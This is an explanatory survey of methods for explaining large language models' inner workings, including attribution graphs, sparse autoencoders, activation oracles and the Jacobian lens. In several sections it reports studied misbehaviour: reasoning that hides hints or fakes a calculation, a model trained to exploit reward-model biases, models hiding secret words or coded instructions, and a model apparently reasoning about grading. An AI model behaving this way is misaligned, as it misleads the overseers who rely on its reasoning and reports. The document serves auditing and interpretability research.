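A fair test would train one architecture on one dataset at many sizes. Pythia comes close, because its models share their design and training text, but the largest has only 12 billion parameters. Even the smallest model would have to be able to do the tasks, which rules out answering multiple-choice questions by letter, as Chinchilla does. To study shortcuts, researchers could add a cue to the training data and vary how reliably it predicts the answer, as Stojnić and colleagues did with compression, but repeat this at every model size.

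To compare how readable models are, researchers would need a better measure than the number of heads or neurons. They could explain the same behaviour in each model, within the same length limit, and ask people who had not seen the model to predict its answers to new questions. The score would be how much better the same people predicted with the explanation than without it. The questions must be new because the account of Chinchilla's heads worked on ordinary lists but partly failed on random letters.

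If size is the main obstacle, explanations of the same length should become less useful as the models grow. If individual neurons remain readable and only become more specific, the explanations should stay about as useful, at least for behaviour that depends on few neurons. Repeating the experiment with a second attention design, trained on the same text, would also test Venkatesh's claim. The largest models would be expensive to train, and most companies that could afford to train them have no reason to build a dozen versions that differ only in size.

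## How much of a large language model's behaviour can be explained today?

Researchers disagree about whether present explanations cover most of what a large language model does or only a few well-chosen examples. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in one open model have a single main job, while Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. These figures measure different things, since a person can know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to say why the model recommended one medicine over another.

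### Three measures of coverage

Nobody has a list of everything a large model does, so researchers measure coverage indirectly. One way is to replace part of the model's activations with the part an explanation accounts for, and see how much performance survives:

share recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explained part) / (loss with the part removed − normal loss)

In an invented example, a model's normal loss is 2.0. The loss rises to 7.0 when researchers replace one layer's activations with their averages, and to 2.5 when they use a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead. The share of loss recovered is (7.0 − 2.5) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 90%. Even with 90% recovered, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 8.2%. The percentage also depends on how much the loss rises when averages replace the activations. If it had risen to 12.0, the same reconstruction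 would score 95%.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs, as Mayne and colleagues did with models' explanations of their own answers. Or they can count the prompts for which a method produces a usable explanation, though someone has to judge what is usable. A method may do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an exact copy of the model would recover all of its performance without explaining how the model works.

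### How an attribution graph explains "Austin"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the most detailed accounts of how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces single answers. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out which, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of the features behind one output and their effects on one another.

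They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to do the work of the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer n is

ŷₙ = D₁,ₙa₁ + D₂,ₙa₂ + … + Dₙ,ₙaₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features at layer k, and Dₖ,ₙ is a table of parameters that turns them into a contribution to layer n.

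Next, they ran Claude on the Dallas sentence and recorded which features were active. They added an "error node" wherever the transcoder's estimate differed from the real MLP output, and fixed the attention shares at the values Claude had computed. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude for this one sentence.

Once attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

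effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × w

where w is the strength of the connection between them for this prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 from a feature for saying a capital, and 0.3 from an error node. Its input is 3.5, and Texas supplies 57% of it.

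A complete graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes those that matter least. According to the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), this usually removes nine in ten nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers name them from the texts that activate them and group similar ones by hand.

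In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes raise the score of "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin". Claude therefore seems to use both two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it against Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised shortcut alone would give no reason to expect that answer.

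### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They admit that this is hard to quantify, and they were judging a tool they had built. The figure doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of Claude's behaviour, because they chose the prompts themselves and say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

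Error nodes make the substitute's output match Claude's, but nobody can interpret them, so they are one gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder without error nodes on a smaller, 18-layer model. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of passages. The researchers used only passages where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. However, the substitute still used the original's attention heads, which the transcoder doesn't explain.

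Because a graph treats the attention shares as fixed, it can show what information the heads moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why they moved it. For some behaviour, that reason is the main thing to explain. Each graph also applies to only one prompt. A different sentence changes the attention shares and therefore the connections, so an explanation of the Dallas sentence may not hold for other questions about capitals.

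### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Researchers also test explanation tools on practical tasks, because a graph can be convincing without being useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple baseline did better than them at detecting harmful intent. The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The test included kinds of message that differed from the training examples.

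This is evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect things people can already label, but not against using them to find things nobody thought to label. Later tests have come closer to the second use. In one, researchers trained a model to assume that its user was of a particular gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the methods that examine a model's internals, sparse autoencoders were the best at uncovering this assumption.

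Methods for explaining language models have done worse on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for surprising replies to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong output range for the function in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the error.

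Such experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by 15 points or less. The predictor sometimes also received descriptions of the 15 most active sparse autoencoder features at positions it chose in the text. These descriptions didn't improve its predictions about either of two models. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor.

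This is a demanding but fair test of an explanation. It is narrower than it may sound, because the predictor could only read the activations, not change them. The interventions that confirmed the Texas step in Claude were not allowed because they would have let the predictor come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

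### What models say about their own reasoning

A much simpler way to get an explanation is to ask the model, or to read the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested these steps by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%.

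At those rates, someone reading the reasoning would usually miss the cause of the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study with more favourable results, which found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, that study used only hints that invited the model to agree with a user, so it doesn't show how the models treat other kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* also cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still leave key factors out of its reasoning, which makes the model hard to monitor.

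*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

An attribution graph can sometimes show that a model reached its answer differently from how its written steps suggest. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5 as part of a calculation, and told it that someone had worked out the result by hand and got 4. Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's written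 steps consistently arrived at those. The graph didn't show why Claude relied on the suggestion, because that depends on attention. The researchers also had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find.

Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their replies. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The improvement therefore seems to come from evidence about past behaviour that any observer could learn from, and there was no sign that the models had access to their own workings.

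### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Another approach is to train a second language model to describe the first one's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations v to the oracle's own activations h at those positions:

new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

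Scaling v to the length of h gives the two equal weight. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, which included yes-or-no questions about texts, questions about a model's instructions, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations.

Tests of the oracles used models with known secrets. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. From the activations, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. In another test, a model followed hidden coded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such specially trained models, so what they had learned carried over to new cases.

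But a correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has read the model's reasoning. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby text, and predicting that text is a large part of an oracle's training. The oracle may instead reconstruct the text and answer from that, a problem researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tests in which reconstructing the text couldn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them.

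*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a fuller account of the work, describes one such test. A model received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing. The researchers picked out 54 neutral phrases from its replies, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in a reply to either version. The oracle examined the activations at the same phrase after each version. In 53 of the 54 cases it gave the same answer for both, and it never correctly identified the missing information. On arithmetic problems, it offered the same few numbers whatever the right answer was. However, when the researchers slightly strengthened a "pirate" direction in the model's activations, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

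A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being given a question. One model, the verbalizer, turns activations into a passage of English, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that passage. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic has used the method to audit new models. In Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, it found cases where the model appeared to reason about how it would be graded, even though neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned grading.

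Such cases are hard to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses evidence that descriptions mention testing more often when a model is being tested, and less often when the prompt looks more realistic. This shows that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that the description correctly states what the model does with that information.

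*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested written descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on questions with known answers. The model had to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of an essay's writer. It was usually more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model did not report when asked directly. Some of that information may have come from the verbalizer, the language model that writes the descriptions, which can make inferences of its own.

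The descriptions also contain many false claims. Penalising these claims late in training made the descriptions more accurate, but penalising them throughout made the descriptions vague. More ordinary training improved some results and worsened others, such as descriptions of how the model solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the goal of reconstruction is part of the cause, because a description can meet it by merely repeating the nearby text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes reconstruction an explicit step. Its method first reconstructs the source text from the activations, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. People can inspect the reconstruction, but this helps more with false claims about the text than with explaining what the model did with it.

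Neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders improved predictions in the CHIVE test. Their descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. For example, a description might mention "max" and a wrong range without giving the connection between them, which is what someone asking for an explanation wants to know.

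### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a method that needs no second language model. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a slight change in the activations h would affect the model's final activations at that position and later ones:

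J = average of (change in final activations / change in h)

They averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and convert the result into token scores, as the model does after its last layer. Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one sentence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. Claude then answered "6".

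Similar exchanges on 50 questions with a known unspoken step produced the expected answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the model used the intermediate step to find the answer, and that the exchanges didn't work merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some "8".

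The directions the lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. Variation is a poor measure of importance, though, and these directions had a large effect on reasoning like that in the spider example. They had much less effect on other tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Much of what a language model does is continue text, and the lens seems to reveal little about how it does that. The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token.

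*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, reproduced several of the paper's results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and expects false positives. A reader of the review reported testing how well the lens detects when a model has silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the reader had set in advance as the threshold for success.

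### Explanations tested on ordinary text

Most of these methods learn from ordinary text, and researchers often test them on it too. Critics object that explanations matter most when a model does something unexpected, which is more likely on unusual inputs. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attempt to get around a model's safety training. An explanation that is wrong about all of these messages and right about the rest is still right 99.99% of the time. A dictionary is also most likely to lack rare concepts.

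testingthewaters raised this about Goodfire's work on neurons and asked which texts it had used. The post lists inputs that would make a harder test, including random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that are known to make models behave strangely, and malicious prompts.

Researchers can apply a tool directly to an unusual input. An attribution graph for a malicious prompt describes how the model processes that prompt, and large error nodes would indicate that the features don't capture this processing well. Lindsey and colleagues built such a graph for a prompt designed to get around Claude's safety training, and found one set of features that made complying more likely and another that made refusing more likely.

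The researchers also describe a transcoder that worked on text unlike its training data. They studied a model that others had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The transcoder's training data included documents about these biases, but no conversations between a user and an assistant. One of its features represented the biases. That feature was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. One bias was a supposed preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the biases lowered the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

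This answers the claim that the tools can't work outside their training data, but it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues point out that special training can leave concepts in the activations that stand out because they have no connection with the prompt, such as a secret word. When a model makes a mistake without such training, the cause is often something in the prompt, like the name "max", which a list of active concepts doesn't single out. Someone also has to notice an unusual input before they can examine it, so a tool that explains a harmful reply afterwards may help engineers fix the model but can't warn them beforehand.

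### Predictions on inputs chosen by someone else

The dispute over coverage would be easier to settle if researchers had to predict a model's behaviour in advance. One group would publish its explanations of the model, and a second group would then choose the inputs, including some of the unusual kinds testingthewaters lists. Before anyone ran the model on those inputs, the first group, or a predictor working from its explanations, would state what the model will do. As a baseline, others would predict the same behaviour from only the prompts and the model's earlier replies.

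The score should cover all the inputs, including those the method can't explain. Suppose that people without explanations correctly predict the model's behaviour on 70 of 100 inputs. A method provides a usable explanation for 25 of the inputs and raises accuracy on those from 70% to 90%. That adds only five correct predictions to the total, although a paper that reported only those 25 inputs would show a gain of 20 percentage points. If the second group picks inputs on which the model often fails, the result would also show whether the explanations help where people most need them.

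CHIVE already does part of this, since it finds its own cases and compares each tool with a predictor that sees only the conversation. But in its cases, editing the prompt reveals the cause, so anyone who can run the model could find the cause that way instead of using a tool. No such check exists for some of the questions auditors care about most, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, without saying so. A tool that predicts well where people can check the answer would give auditors a reason to trust it on these questions too.
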